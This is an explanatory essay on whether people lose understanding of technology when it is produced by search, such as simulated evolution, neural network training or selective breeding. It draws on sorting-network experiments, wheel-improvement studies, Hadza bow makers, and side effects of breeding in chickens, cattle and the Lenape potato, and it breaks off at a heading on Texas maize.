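# Whether human understanding of technology is lost when tools are built by other tools

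## What it means to understand a machine

People use tools to make other tools. A lathe cuts the screws for the next lathe, and a compiler (a program that translates a programmer's code into instructions for a processor) can translate the source code of its own replacement. Often somebody planned the new tool and can explain how it works. But animal breeders, engineers who let a computer evolve circuits, and developers who train neural networks all produce things that work but that nobody can fully explain. The question is whether people then lose an understanding of technology that they would otherwise have had, and whether the loss matters as long as the product works.

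In early experiments with simulated evolution, Danny Hillis, the American inventor who co-founded the parallel computing company Thinking Machines, had a computer breed programs that sort numbers. In *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 2016, he recalled that the programs sorted perfectly and far more efficiently than anything he could write himself. He said he could see every line of their code but could not explain why that sequence of instructions sorted numbers.

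### Four things to know about a device

Hillis knew some things about his programs but not others, so we need to distinguish between kinds of understanding. A person may know how to use a device, what each of its parts does, why the parts together produce the result, and how the device would behave if somebody changed it. Someone can have some of this knowledge without the rest, as with a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner. The technician knows which settings bring out soft tissue. An engineer may also know that the main magnet polarises the tissue, the shim coils even out the magnetic field, and the gradient system locates the region to scan. Somebody could learn all that as a list and still not understand how the scanner produces a picture. They would also need to know the physics that connects polarised protons, the signal they give off and the image on the screen. A person who knows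 the physics can also work out what would go wrong without the shim coils, which they couldn't do from the list alone.

A functional decomposition describes a system as parts, each with its own role. Hillis had every instruction in his programs, but he could not say what roles the instructions played in the sorting. He compared the programs to the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped all of its few hundred nerve cells and their connections, but by his account they still could not explain how it works.

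Philosophers have written much more about understanding in science than about understanding in technology. In one of the best-developed theories of scientific understanding, Henk de Regt treats understanding as a skill: scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them, which means they can see roughly what follows from the theory without doing the exact calculation. *Technological Understanding* (de Jong and De Haro, 2025) extends this idea to machines. On this account, a person understands an aim technologically when they can achieve it by using an artifact, and the artifact is intelligible to them if they can foresee the characteristic consequences of operating it without operating it. Somebody who understands an umbrella expects it to keep off the rain and to do worse in a strong wind. A radiologist can predict how a change of settings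 will affect an MRI image, but to most other people the scanner is a black box.

This is a sensible test of a user's understanding, but an easy one to pass. Anyone who knows that Hillis's programs sort lists can predict that a jumbled list will come out ordered. De Jong and De Haro require more of a designer, who must be able to reason about how changes to the artifact's structure would change what it produces. They hold that successful design always demonstrates this kind of understanding. Hillis's programs look like a counterexample, because they worked and he could not explain them. The claim survives only if what Hillis did was not design, and there are good grounds for saying it was not.

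### Opaque to whom

A system is opaque to a person who cannot follow its steps from input to output. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher who wrote about computer simulation, defined a process as opaque to a particular agent at a particular time when that agent does not know all the elements of the process that are relevant to explaining it. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, concludes from this that no system is opaque in itself. He also warns against equating transparency with access to the numbers inside a system. Developers of a neural network usually have all its parameter values, yet they are often the first to ask for an explanation. Different people also need different knowledge. In a bank that scores loan applications by computer, the teller has to know what sort of data goes into each field, while the engineer who maintains the system has to find and alter the variables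 that turn the data into a score.

Jenna Burrell pointed out in 2016 that opacity in machine learning can come from the user as well as from the system, a point Wood and Rebera (2026) take up in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. One form she describes is technical illiteracy, which training fixes. Wood and Rebera add that even a competent person may not understand a system if it is too large, or if its developer retrains it every few weeks, before anyone has finished reviewing the last version. They call all this opacity in practice, and distinguish it from opacity in principle, where no human is in a position to understand the system. They use "in principle" broadly, to include systems whose underlying mathematics nobody has worked out yet, so some systems they count as opaque in principle could later be understood.

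If opacity is relative to persons, the question is who, if anyone, understands a given machine. One person rarely understands even a simple thing completely. Alex Flint's 2020 essay *Search versus design* describes a person who builds a shed from timber. The builder knows that the timber is strong, can be sawn and will not bend, and leaves the milling to others. A programmer who stores data in Postgres, a widely used database, thinks in rows and tables and leaves the handling of the computer's memory to the people who wrote Postgres. Many engineers can share the work of designing a car only because it divides into assemblies, such as the engine and transmission, that can each be described briefly and accurately. Perhaps none of them understands the whole car, but together they could answer any question about it.

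A driver who cannot explain a gearbox lacks knowledge that someone else has, so the community has lost nothing. Understanding is lost in the strict sense only when nobody has it, as with Hillis's programs. Even there, "loss" needs some care, because nobody ever had the explanation. The programs lack the explanation that would have come with them if a person had written them. A firm can end up equally ignorant when its last expert on an old system retires, but it is more likely to recover the understanding if the system is legible. Legibility is the degree to which a competent person can work out from a system how it does what it does.

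### Search and design

Flint's essay is mainly about why some ways of making things yield legible products and others do not. In design, a person builds an artifact from parts whose roles they can state. In search, a procedure generates many candidates and keeps those that score best on a measure called the objective, without providing an explanation of why they score well. Simulated evolution and neural network training are both searches. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's numerical weights, each time slightly in the direction that improves the score.

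Like Hillis, he uses sorting as his example. Someone needs a routine that puts whole numbers in ascending order, lives depend on its never failing, and the person knows nothing of the computer science of sorting. One option is to train a neural network. Conditions for this are nearly ideal, because the person knows exactly what a sorted list is, can produce unlimited training examples and knows what inputs are possible. But even if the network passes every test, the tests only went up to some longest list and some largest number, and the tester can only hope that the network still works beyond those limits. Judging a system only by its outputs on chosen inputs is called black-box testing.

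The other option is to write a short program. It might find the smallest number not yet placed, move it to the end of the output and repeat until none remain. Each pass adds the next number in order, so the output is sorted whatever the length of the list. This argument covers lists nobody has tried, and people can make it because they can state what each step does. Flint says that if he had to vouch for the network, he would try to make the same kind of argument, though it would be harder. He would study the network layer by layer, write rough code for what each piece seemed to do, and join the pieces until he could judge whether the whole was a correct sorting method.

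An actual experiment now comes close to Flint's imagined one. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers. The networks sorted such lists perfectly. They had the same layout and the same training data in the same order, and differed only in their random starting weights. Each had two attention layers, the stages at which a transformer combines information from across the list. When the researchers switched off the second layer, some networks still sorted without error, while the rest got almost no lists right. The networks that used both layers also sorted lists much longer than 16 almost perfectly. Those that used only the first did not, and they failed even on short lists when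 the numbers were consecutive, such as 41 to 56 in shuffled order.

The researchers trace the difference to the gaps between neighbouring values. For *K* different numbers drawn at random from 1 to *N*, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is (*N* + 1)/(*K* + 1), which is about 15 for 16 numbers out of 256 and exactly 1 for all 256. Small gaps were therefore rare in training, and mishandling them barely lowered a network's score. Random tests would hardly have exposed the weakness either. In a variant with training lists of 32 numbers, the one-layer solutions got only 89% of positions right on a fully consecutive list, but the expected frequency of such a list in training was 10⁻³⁹, so random testing would almost certainly never produce one.

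This supports Flint, with some reservations. A tester who tried longer lists would have caught the fault without looking inside the network. Looking inside gave a reason for the fault, which suggested other inputs to try. The fault also occurred in a very small network. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each attention layer two "heads", which work in parallel, instead of one, every network handled longer lists. On the related task of finding the smallest number in a list, the pattern reversed and the one-layer solutions did better, so the more elaborate mechanism is not always safer.

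The experiment also shows why search need not produce legible parts. This kind of objective scores candidates only on their outputs, so it does not favour a candidate made of tidy parts over a tangled one with the same outputs. Which kind the search finds depends on how many there are of each and on where it starts. Flint argues that unreadable programs vastly outnumber readable ones among those that the rules of Python, a common programming language, would allow. He presumes that the same is true of neural networks, and that a search that happened to start at a legible network would probably drift away from it.

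Human designers, unlike search, must divide a complicated thing into parts to keep it in mind. Flint describes a designer who builds something that runs, rearranges it into pieces that each have a simple and accurate description, and then builds on those pieces. He calls a description accurate if someone can treat the piece as being that simple without harm or surprise. Search builds things and scores them, but it does not rearrange them into such pieces.

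The score ignores legibility by construction, at least where nobody has added legibility to the objective. The claim that legible candidates are rare is more of a guess, and the evidence from small networks is mixed. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) analysed a one-layer sorting network and found specialised components. Which components formed depended on the gaps between numbers in the training lists and on how much those gaps varied. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) trained 46 small networks, many of them more than 99.999% accurate, and recovered an exact method that a person can follow. It runs from left to right, whereas schoolchildren learn to add from the right. A search can evidently produce legible parts. But these are tiny networks on tasks with known answers, and when Gatmiry and colleagues looked briefly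 at four-layer sorting networks, they no longer found the clear division of labour they had seen in two layers.

### Chains of tools

An opaque part can still be useful inside something larger. Flint's example is a network that labels pictures as cats or dogs. From outside, it simply takes in a picture and returns a label with a probability. A programmer can build on it without knowing how it works inside. Another tool may also use the part, which is then an intermediate design, meaning a design that one tool produces, another tool uses, and no person needs to read.

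Hillis described such a chain in the same interview. He observed that people had still chosen the number of layers and training examples for the program that learned the board game Go, and he wanted simulated evolution to do that tinkering instead. Evolution would produce a network's layout, an intermediate design that training would turn into a working system. The inside of a trained network was already hard to understand when people chose the layout, but they could at least explain their choice. Hillis accepted that his approach might produce an artificial intelligence that nobody quite understood.

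A chain of opaque tools brings two difficulties that a single one does not. First, nobody chooses the inputs to the later links. Suppose an engineer tests one of the one-layer sorting networks on random lists, finds no errors, and connects it to a program that hands out consecutive serial numbers. The network now routinely receives exactly the lists on which it fails. Second, an odd feature in the final product is harder to explain. Its cause may lie in an intermediate design that nobody has looked at, and the reason for that design may lie in the tool that made it, so each explanation may lead back to another opaque link.

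However, a tool that people don't understand can make a product that they do, so opacity does not necessarily build up along a chain of tools. *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model* (2025) notes that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, has led to improvements in the standard C++ sorting routine of LLVM, a collection of compiler software. A programmer who can follow the improved routine and see that it sorts does not need to understand the network that helped to find it.

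## Tools improved by people who could not explain them

Machine-made tools can deprive people of understanding only if earlier toolmakers had it. Researchers who study cultural evolution, the way skills and customs change as people learn them from one another, disagree about whether they did. The features of a bow, for example, interact. *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*, by Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, notes that adjusting a bowstring to make the arrow faster may also make the bow vibrate more and shoot worse. Bow makers may have reasoned their way through such problems, or they may have copied the best bows they knew, changed something now and then, and kept the changes that helped. Over many generations, this copying could produce an excellent bow without anyone knowing why it shot so well, much as breeders improved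 their animals without knowing any genetics.

### The wheel experiment

In a study published in 2019, Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested whether copying and selection are enough to improve a tool without understanding it. They built a wheel with four spokes that rolled on its axle down a pair of sloping rails about a metre long. The weight on each spoke could be set in 12 positions, allowing 12⁴ = 20,736 different wheels. The participants, students in the French city of Lille, chose the positions on a computer and watched an experimenter set up and release the real wheel. They worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five trials and earned more money for faster wheels. Every student after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two settings and their speeds before starting.

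On their last trial, the first students in the chains got the wheel to an average speed of 123.6 metres per hour. The fifth students reached 145.7, cutting the time to cover a metre from about 29 seconds to roughly 25. The fastest possible wheel could reach about 154, so four handovers closed just over 70% of the gap.

After the trials, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel would reach the bottom first, or that they would tie. The first students got 4.60 right on average and the fifth students 4.47. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 3.3, so the students knew something about the wheel. But the later students knew no more than the first, even though their wheels were much better.

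Two things determine how fast this wheel goes. One is its moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to set the wheel spinning. A weight of mass *m* at distance *d* from the axle adds *md*² to it. Because the distance is squared, the position of the weights matters a great deal: sliding one from the innermost position (6.5 cm) to the outermost (about 37 cm) multiplies its contribution by about 33. If we ignore friction, a balanced wheel of total mass *M* and moment of inertia *I*, on an axle of radius *r*, has this speed after dropping a height *h*:

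*v* = √(2*gh* / (1 + *I*/*Mr*²))

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The larger *I* is, the more of the energy from the fall goes into spinning the wheel and the less into moving it down the track. So the weights should sit close to the axle.

The other factor is the centre of mass, the average position of all the wheel's mass. If the weights sit at unequal distances, the centre of mass lies off the axle. When a wheel rolls from left to right, a centre of mass that starts above and to the right of the axle falls in the direction the wheel has to turn, which gives the wheel a better start. But the only way to shift the centre of mass is to move a weight outwards, which raises the moment of inertia, so the best wheel is a compromise. Saral and colleagues later built a computer simulation of the task, in which the best setting had the top weight in position 5, the right one in position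 3 and the other two in position 1, closest to the axle. Someone who knew only one of the two principles would probably miss this setting.

Derex and his colleagues also ran 14 chains in which each student could write a short theory of the wheel for the next one. Speeds rose at about the same rate as before, and understanding hardly changed, although the last students in these chains scored slightly better than those in the chains without theories. The theories were mostly poor. Of the 56 students who inherited one, 15 got a theory about inertia, 17 got one about the centre of mass and only 6 got both. The other 18 got something irrelevant.

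A half-right theory also hurt students' understanding of what it left out. Students who had read about inertia did better on the inertia questions than students with no theory, but worse on the questions about the centre of mass. Those who had read about the centre of mass showed the reverse. This was probably because a theory narrowed what people tried. Students who believed in compact, balanced wheels built little else, so they never saw what an unbalanced one could do. Even among students with no theory, those who happened to build only balanced wheels had the same lopsided knowledge. *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners' exploration* (Derex, Bonnefon, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) describes the same narrowing. With two variables, the gain on one made up for the loss on the other, but with twenty, a theory about one of them might do more harm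 than good.

In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, however, the researcher Olivier Morin objected that learners do not tinker at random, and pointed out that the students had avoided settings that were bad on both counts. Derex's team accepts that intelligence plays some part, but Boyd thought the evidence, on balance, favoured cultural accumulation.

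### The Hadza bow makers

The French students had only about 20 minutes with an unfamiliar wheel, which may be why they did not work out its physics. The Hadza of Tanzania, who live by foraging and rely on bows for food, use their bows all their lives. In *The role of causal knowledge in the evolution of traditional technology*, Harris, Boyd and Wood (2021) interviewed skilled Hadza bow makers about the trade-offs in building a bow and compared their answers with engineering research and experiments. The bow makers understood some of the mechanical trade-offs but not others, and some of their important design choices seemed to follow custom.

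According to Space War's *Tanzanian bow and arrow hunters offer insight on evolution of technology*, Hadza boys start making bows as young as three and get better at it as they grow up, but the researchers found no evidence that their understanding of why bows work also grew with age. They also found no evidence that some bow makers understood significantly more than others, or that those with more understanding made better bows.

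The bow study is better evidence than the wheel in one respect, because it concerns a real technology that people depend on. But an interview only captures what a person can put into words, and a bow maker may feel something in the wood that he cannot explain. The study also provides little evidence about how the design arose. An earlier bow maker may have understood a trade-off and passed on the resulting shape without the reason.

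Even so, it undermines the idea that people fully understood their tools until machines got involved. Where the Hadza were wrong, apparently nobody in the community knew the right answer. But the bow could still be understood. It has few parts, all visible, and engineers could work out the trade-offs its makers had missed.

### Does reasoning matter after all?

François Osiurak, a psychologist in Lyon, was already arguing the opposite when the wheel experiment came out. In *The elephant in the room*, he and Reynaud suggested that theories of technological progress had concentrated on social skills such as teaching and imitation and neglected technical reasoning, the ability to reason about the physical properties of objects, often without words. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, Osiurak recalls that the result contradicted his view, and that a couple of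 weeks later he and his colleagues noticed a problem with the test. One of the three possible answers, "no difference", was never correct. Students who assumed that each answer was correct equally often might have picked it a third of the time and lost those points whatever they knew.

The worry is reasonable. Someone who never answered "no difference" and chose between the two wheels by tossing a coin would average 5 out of 10, which is more than the students scored in either the first or the fifth generation. A test on which participants score lower than they would by tossing a coin may well miss a modest gain in knowledge.

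Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) built their own wheel, wrote two new tests of 24 questions without the troublesome option, and added a control group who never worked with the wheel. Their paper, *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, reported that understanding rose along with speed. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* (Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues, 2022) described a further experiment, in which participants received only partial or degraded information about what their predecessors had done. The wheels still improved, the solutions grew more alike from one generation to the next, and understanding increased again. The researchers argue that participants were reconstructing good solutions for themselves, since they could not simply have copied them.

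The two findings are mostly compatible. Derex and his colleagues claimed that a technology can improve without better understanding. Osiurak's group showed that understanding can improve at the same time. A person who handles faster and faster wheels may well learn something from them, even if that knowledge didn't make the wheels faster. The findings conflict over whether students in this task learn anything as the chain goes on, and on that question the better-designed test deserves more weight.

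A third team, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, ran the task in Gothenburg with 90 people and reported the results in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024). They used the original ten pairs of wheels without the "no difference" option. Scores rose slightly but were unrelated to the speed of people's wheels. The team also graded participants' written theories from 0 to 4. These grades improved over the first four generations, and people with better theories had faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed because participants had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them. That is plausible, although better theories and faster wheels would be correlated along a chain even if neither caused the other.

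Nobody has settled what would count as understanding here. In *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, Cecilia Heyes complains that Osiurak and his co-authors leave it unclear whether technical reasoning is a special way of thinking or ordinary reasoning about physical things. She is just as critical of the other side for defining copying by its results without asking what goes on in the copier's head.

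### Taking the reasons away

Previous experiments had checked whether understanding rose with performance. Saral and colleagues tested the question more directly by varying whether there was anything to understand. Across two experiments, 900 people in chains of five adjusted four weights or sliders. Some saw a simulated wheel, while others saw only abstract sliders that paid the same as the matching wheel settings. For the rest, the researchers shuffled the payoffs at random among the settings. Each setting still paid the same every time, but people could not use its payoff to predict those of its neighbours.

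Payoffs rose over the generations even with the shuffled sliders, by about 1.3 pence per trial with each generation in the first experiment and 1.0 in the second, out of a maximum of 40. These participants could not have reasoned their way to better settings, because the payoffs followed no pattern. They tried different settings, and those that paid well sometimes stayed in the chain. In Flint's terms, this was a search carried out by people instead of a computer.

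Reasoning did help when participants could use it. In the first experiment, those whose sliders followed the wheel's physics earned about 11 pence more per trial than those with shuffled sliders. Much of this advantage was luck, because beginners liked to set all four sliders at equal distances, and a balanced wheel always rolls. For the second experiment, the researchers made one weight heavier and rewarded slow wheels instead of fast ones, which removed this head start. The advantage fell to about 4 pence, and most of it came in the first three generations. A rough idea of what works helps people find a good design quickly, but it is less useful for the last small improvements. Knowing that the task involved a wheel, and watching it roll, gave no further advantage over the abstract sliders.

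This is the best evidence in the dispute, and it partly supports both sides. Selection can improve a device that nobody understands, but even partial understanding speeds up the improvement.

### From wheels to complicated machines

The conditions were very favourable to selection, though. A participant could move one weight a little and, in Lille, see the wheel's speed as a single number within about half a minute. A wheel that failed to roll used up one trial. People cannot try things and keep what works in the same way when a change takes years to show its effects or a failure kills someone. Bow makers are somewhere in between, since a hunter finds out fairly soon whether a new bow shoots well, but may go without a meal if it doesn't.

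Participants were also improving a wheel that someone else had designed, so the experiments cannot show whether copying and selection could have produced the wheel, the rails and the timer. Saral and colleagues acknowledge that inventing a technology, for instance by combining parts from different fields, may take more reasoning than adjusting one. It is also hard to generalize from a wheel with only four settings to a machine with thousands of interacting parts. Complexity makes a device harder to improve by reasoning, but it also makes the device harder to copy and leaves far more combinations to search. Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, studied people making baskets and argue that a person can often work out how to make a simple tool from a finished one, but that this becomes implausible when the construction is hard to follow.

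Selection also preserves what worked under past conditions. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* discusses people who prepare manioc, a root that can be poisonous, by a traditional method whose steps they cannot explain. The method works as long as nothing changes, but if the usual materials run out or the tool has to do a new job, they may need to know why each step was there. The wheel is a simple example. When Saral and colleagues began to reward slow wheels and made the right weight heavier, the best setting changed from 5, 3, 1 and 1 (top, right, bottom and left) to 11, 6, 12 and 8. A chain that had inherited only fast settings would have had to start searching again, whereas someone who knew about inertia and the centre of mass could have worked out roughly where to look.

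## Selective breeding: choosing results without knowing the genes

Plant and animal breeders search for improvements much as the students did with the wheel. They breed from the individuals that do best on a measure such as milk yield or fruit size, then do the same with the next generation. An engineer can write down the physics of the wheel in a line or two, but a cow has thousands of genes that affect one another. People bred livestock and crops for thousands of years before anyone knew genes existed.

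### What breeders knew in Darwin's time

In *The Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin described two ways people change a breed. In methodical selection, the breeder has a definite aim. Sir John Sebright, who bred pigeons, used to say that he could produce any given feather in three years but needed six for the head and beak. In unconscious selection, the breeder doesn't intend to change the breed. A man who keeps pointers, for example, gets the best dogs he can and breeds from the best of those, which alters the breed over centuries. Two sheep owners, Buckley and Burgess, had each bred from the same original stock for more than fifty years without bringing in other sheep. Their flocks became so different that they looked like different varieties, a result neither man could have expected or wanted.

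Breeding took great skill. Darwin thought that not one man in a thousand had the eye and judgement to become an eminent breeder, and he had tried in vain to see some of the differences breeders selected. Yet he called the laws of inheritance "quite unknown". Nobody could say why a child sometimes took after its grandfather, or why a peculiarity passed to one sex and not the other. Like the Hadza bow makers, breeders could get the result while being wrong about some of what lay behind it. Every breeder Darwin had talked to wrongly believed that the main breeds of their animal came from separate wild species, and a famous raiser of Hereford cattle would have laughed at the idea that his herd descended from longhorns.

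Darwin also noticed that traits tend to change together. Pigeons with short beaks have small feet, for example, so a breeder who selects for the beak will change the feet as well. Darwin attributed this to "mysterious laws of the correlation of growth". He pointed out that people can hardly select for anything they cannot see from outside, and rarely care about what is inside. A breeder could therefore change an animal's internal organs for generations without noticing.

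### The breeder's equation

In the twentieth century, breeders learned to predict how far selection would move a trait. Their basic tool is the breeder's equation:

*R* = *h*²*S*

The selection differential, *S*, is how far the chosen parents' average is above the average of the population they came from. The response, *R*, is how far their offspring's average is above that same population average. The heritability, *h*², is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences that parents reliably pass on. If a population averages 100 units, the chosen parents average 110, and the heritability is 0.3, then *R* = *h*²*S* = 0.3 × 10 = 3, and the offspring should average 103.

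The other seven units disappear because an animal that scores 110 has usually had good luck as well as good genes. It may have had better feed, or a lucky combination of genes that breaks up when it reproduces. *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a textbook chapter by Bruce Walsh and Michael Lynch, derives the equation from this idea. An animal's breeding value is the part of its genetic merit that it passes on. If an animal scores *z* in a population with mean *μ*, the best estimate of its breeding value from that score alone is *h*²(*z* − *μ*). Across all the chosen parents, *z* − *μ* averages *S*, so their average breeding value is *h*²*S*. Offspring inherit, on average, the mean of their parents' breeding values, so the response is also *h*²*S*.

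This calculation doesn't refer to any particular gene. A breeder can work out *S* from farm records and estimate *h*² by plotting offspring against the average of their two parents. The slope of the fitted line is the heritability, as long as families don't resemble one another for some other reason, such as living on the same farm. Karl Pearson, a founder of modern statistics, had elements of the equation in 1903, and the American animal breeder Jay Lush popularised it in 1937. Biologists didn't show that genes consist of DNA until the 1940s.

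The same method can predict results that look absurd. In the textbook's measurements of fruit fly bristles, sons took after their fathers much less than daughters did. The slopes for sons were 0.13 on fathers and 0.39 on mothers, while those for daughters were 0.40 and 0.32. Suppose a breeder chooses fathers with two bristles more than average and mothers with one fewer. Daughters should then gain 0.40 × 2 − 0.32 × 1 = 0.48 bristles, while sons should lose 0.13, the opposite of what the breeder selected in each sex. Someone with the four slopes can predict this without knowing why sons resemble their fathers so little.

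The predictions go out of date because selection changes how common each gene variant is. This changes the heritability by an amount that is very hard to predict over many generations. *Quantitative Genetics* (2019), a set of university course notes, describes how researchers in the 1980s and 1990s applied breeders' methods to wild populations and found that they could predict evolution without knowing the genes involved, "at least for a few generations". The equation also assumes that a given advantage in the parents always produces the same advantage in the offspring, which can fail if a single gene has a large effect. Still, a breeder can remeasure the heritability every few generations and carry on. Traits that nobody is measuring cause more serious problems.

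### Changes nobody selected for

Darwin's correlation of growth now has a formula as well. If a breeder selects for trait X, the correlated response is the change this brings about in another trait, Y:

*CR* = *i* × *h*X × *h*Y × *r*G × *σ*Y

Here *i* is the intensity of selection, the number of standard deviations by which the chosen parents exceed the average for X. The two *h* terms are the square roots of the two heritabilities. *r*G is the genetic correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how strongly the genetic influences on the two traits are associated. *σ*Y is the standard deviation of Y, which measures how much individuals vary in it.

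If *i* = 1, *h*X = *h*Y = 0.5, *r*G = −0.4 and *σ*Y = 10, then *CR* = 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.4) × 10 = −1, so Y falls by one unit each generation. If X also has a standard deviation of 10, it rises by 2.5 units each generation. A breeder who records only X sees steady progress, but after ten generations at these rates, Y has fallen by one standard deviation.

*Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* (Rauw, Kanis and colleagues, 1998) gives two reasons why traits may be genetically correlated. One gene may affect both traits (pleiotropy), or separate genes may lie so close together on a chromosome that animals usually inherit them together. A breeder can eventually separate neighbouring genes by crossing animals, because chromosomes exchange pieces between generations, but cannot separate two effects of the same gene this way.

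A farmer who compares animals won't necessarily see the problem. Well-fed cows may give more milk and also conceive more easily, for instance, even though the genes that raise milk yield reduce fertility. Estimating the genetic correlation requires records of both traits in many related animals. Even then, Rauw and colleagues note, the estimates are seldom precise and may differ between populations. Breeders can therefore use the formula to predict side effects only on traits they already record.

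### Chickens that could not be overfed

The review by Rauw and colleagues draws on more than 100 publications about chickens, turkeys, pigs and dairy cattle. In one comparison it cites of broilers, which are chickens raised for meat, 9.7% of birds from a 1991 commercial strain died by 42 days of age, against 2.2% from a randomly bred line dating back to 1957. A defect of the growing leg bone affected 47.5% of the modern birds and 1.2% of the 1957 line. The two lines came from different populations, so selection may not explain the whole gap. Turkeys selected for muscle became so heavy that males injured females during mating, and breeders switched entirely to artificial insemination, which allowed them to keep selecting for weight.

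Another experiment suggests how the extra weight came about. Researchers had bred one line of chickens for high weight at eight weeks and another for low weight. When they damaged the part of the brain that curbs hunger, the light birds became obese, as expected, but the heavy birds did not change. Apparently selection had already impaired this mechanism in the heavy line. Force-feeding experiments also supported this. Day-old chicks of the light line could take in 150% more than they ate by choice, whereas chicks of the heavy line already ate as much as they could hold. The heavy line also digested its food better, so appetite was not the only cause. But a breeder who only weighs the birds cannot tell whether a chicken is heavy because it uses its food well or because it no longer feels full.

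The evidence on cattle was more mixed. The review lists a selection experiment with 625 Holstein dairy cows in which the time from calving to the next conception followed the same trend in selected and unselected cows. In another, with only 20 cows, the selected cows took 217 days to conceive again and the others took 74. Much of the remaining data came from working farms, where a farmer may well wait longer before breeding a high-yielding cow again or give her more chances to conceive. Rauw and colleagues were also looking specifically for undesirable effects, and they accept that selection probably has desirable side effects too.

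Later work makes the case for cattle much stronger. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) describes two University of Minnesota herds, one kept without selection since 1964 and the other selected for milk. Milk yield and fertility stayed level in the unselected herd. The selected herd followed the national trend. Between 1964 and 2004, the yearly milk yield of American Holsteins rose by 79%, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg, and cows came to need about 30 days longer to conceive. Both herds were managed the same way, so management cannot be the main reason for the decline in fertility. Nobody was selecting for lower fertility, and the United States had no national genetic evaluation of cow fertility until 2003.

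Rauw and colleagues favour an explanation called resource allocation theory. An animal divides a limited supply of energy and nutrients among growth, milk, reproduction, movement and fighting off disease. If breeders push more of the supply into milk, less remains for everything else, and the losses should appear first in the traits they left out of the breeding goal. This is a coarse kind of understanding that doesn't involve any particular gene, but breeders can use it to work out roughly where to look for trouble.

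### Breeding for more than one thing

If the trouble comes from leaving traits out of the objective, breeders can add them. The Nordic countries have included fertility in their selection index, the combined score they use to rank dairy cattle, since 1994. According to *Variance components and correlations of female fertility traits in Chinese Holstein population*, the genetic trend for fertility in Nordic Holstein bulls has since risen. Groen Kennisnet, a Dutch site for agricultural education, calls this approach "corrective breeding" and says attention generally shifted towards health and reproduction around 2000.

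Fertility is hard to correct, however, because so little of its variation is heritable. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* (Weller, Gershoni and Ezra, 2022) gives heritability estimates for Israeli cattle of 0.4 for protein yield and 0.05 for conception, with a genetic correlation of −0.38 between them. With those figures in the formula, one standard deviation of selection for protein lowers conception by √0.4 × √0.05 × 0.38, or about 0.054 standard deviations. The same amount of selection for conception, based on each cow's own record, would raise it by only 0.05, so the two effects would roughly cancel out.

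Breeders get around this by collecting more records. With a heritability of 0.05, a cow's own record has a correlation of only 0.22 with her true breeding value. But by the formula in the Walsh and Lynch textbook, the average record of 100 daughters has a correlation of about 0.75 with their father's true breeding value. Large-scale record-keeping therefore let breeders select for fertility before anyone knew which genes had reduced it.

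Even so, the conflict between the traits remains. A paper on American Holsteins, *Genome-wide association and genomic prediction for a reproductive index summarizing fertility outcomes*, calls low fertility a persistent challenge. Turkey breeders have included leg health in their programmes since the 1970s, and companies now score how their birds walk. Yet *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm* (2026) cites an estimate that each unit of genetic improvement in body weight would still lower walking ability by 0.27 units. Fast-growing broiler lines also generally walk worse than slow-growing ones. *Locomotor Health in Modern Broiler Chickens* (2026) cautions against blaming selection for growth alone, because breeders changed body weight, breast muscle and body proportions at the same time, and all of these alter the load on the legs. Once breeders notice a decline,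 they can slow or reverse it by selecting for a wider set of traits, but growth or yield then usually improves more slowly.

### The Lenape potato

The people who eat a food crop may be the first to notice a problem with it. In the 1960s, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), Penn State University and the Wise Potato Chip Company bred a potato called Lenape for making crisps. It was starchy and low in the sugars that turn brown in hot oil, so it fried to an even gold. Koerth-Baker (2013), in *The case of the poison potato*, reports that some of the first people to eat it, mostly breeders and others in the trade, developed severe nausea.

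Potatoes defend themselves with bitter, toxic compounds called glycoalkaloids, the best known of which is solanine. All potatoes contain some, and frost or sunlight can raise the level, so Lenape's growing conditions might have been to blame. To check, USDA grew Lenape and five other varieties at 39 places around the country and published the results in 1974. By Koerth-Baker's account, Lenape had close to 30 mg of solanine per 100 g wherever it grew, compared with about 8 mg in an average Russet, so the cause was genetic. *AV 21, Solanum tuberosum L., 'LENAPE'*, the entry in USDA's seed and plant collection, records that Lenape was released in 1967 and left the market in 1970 because of its glycoalkaloids. Laboratories now use it as a standard for high glycoalkaloid levels in potatoes.

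The breeders had selected for frying quality and got a potato that was also well protected against pests. The entomologist Fred Gould told Koerth-Baker that a breeder seeking pest resistance may bring in a whole chromosome from a wild potato, with many genes besides the one they want. Selection within ordinary potatoes can also bring unintended changes. In a later experiment, seven rounds of selection for resistance to the potato leafhopper more than doubled the two main glycoalkaloids in the tubers.

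Breeders could have prevented this failure without knowing Lenape's genes. Chemists had known for decades that potatoes contain solanine and that too much of it makes people ill. A laboratory could have measured it before the potato went on sale. The case later influenced how USDA tests new varieties. Black-box testing works well here because the testers know which output to check and the result doesn't depend much on where the potato grows.

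### Texas maize

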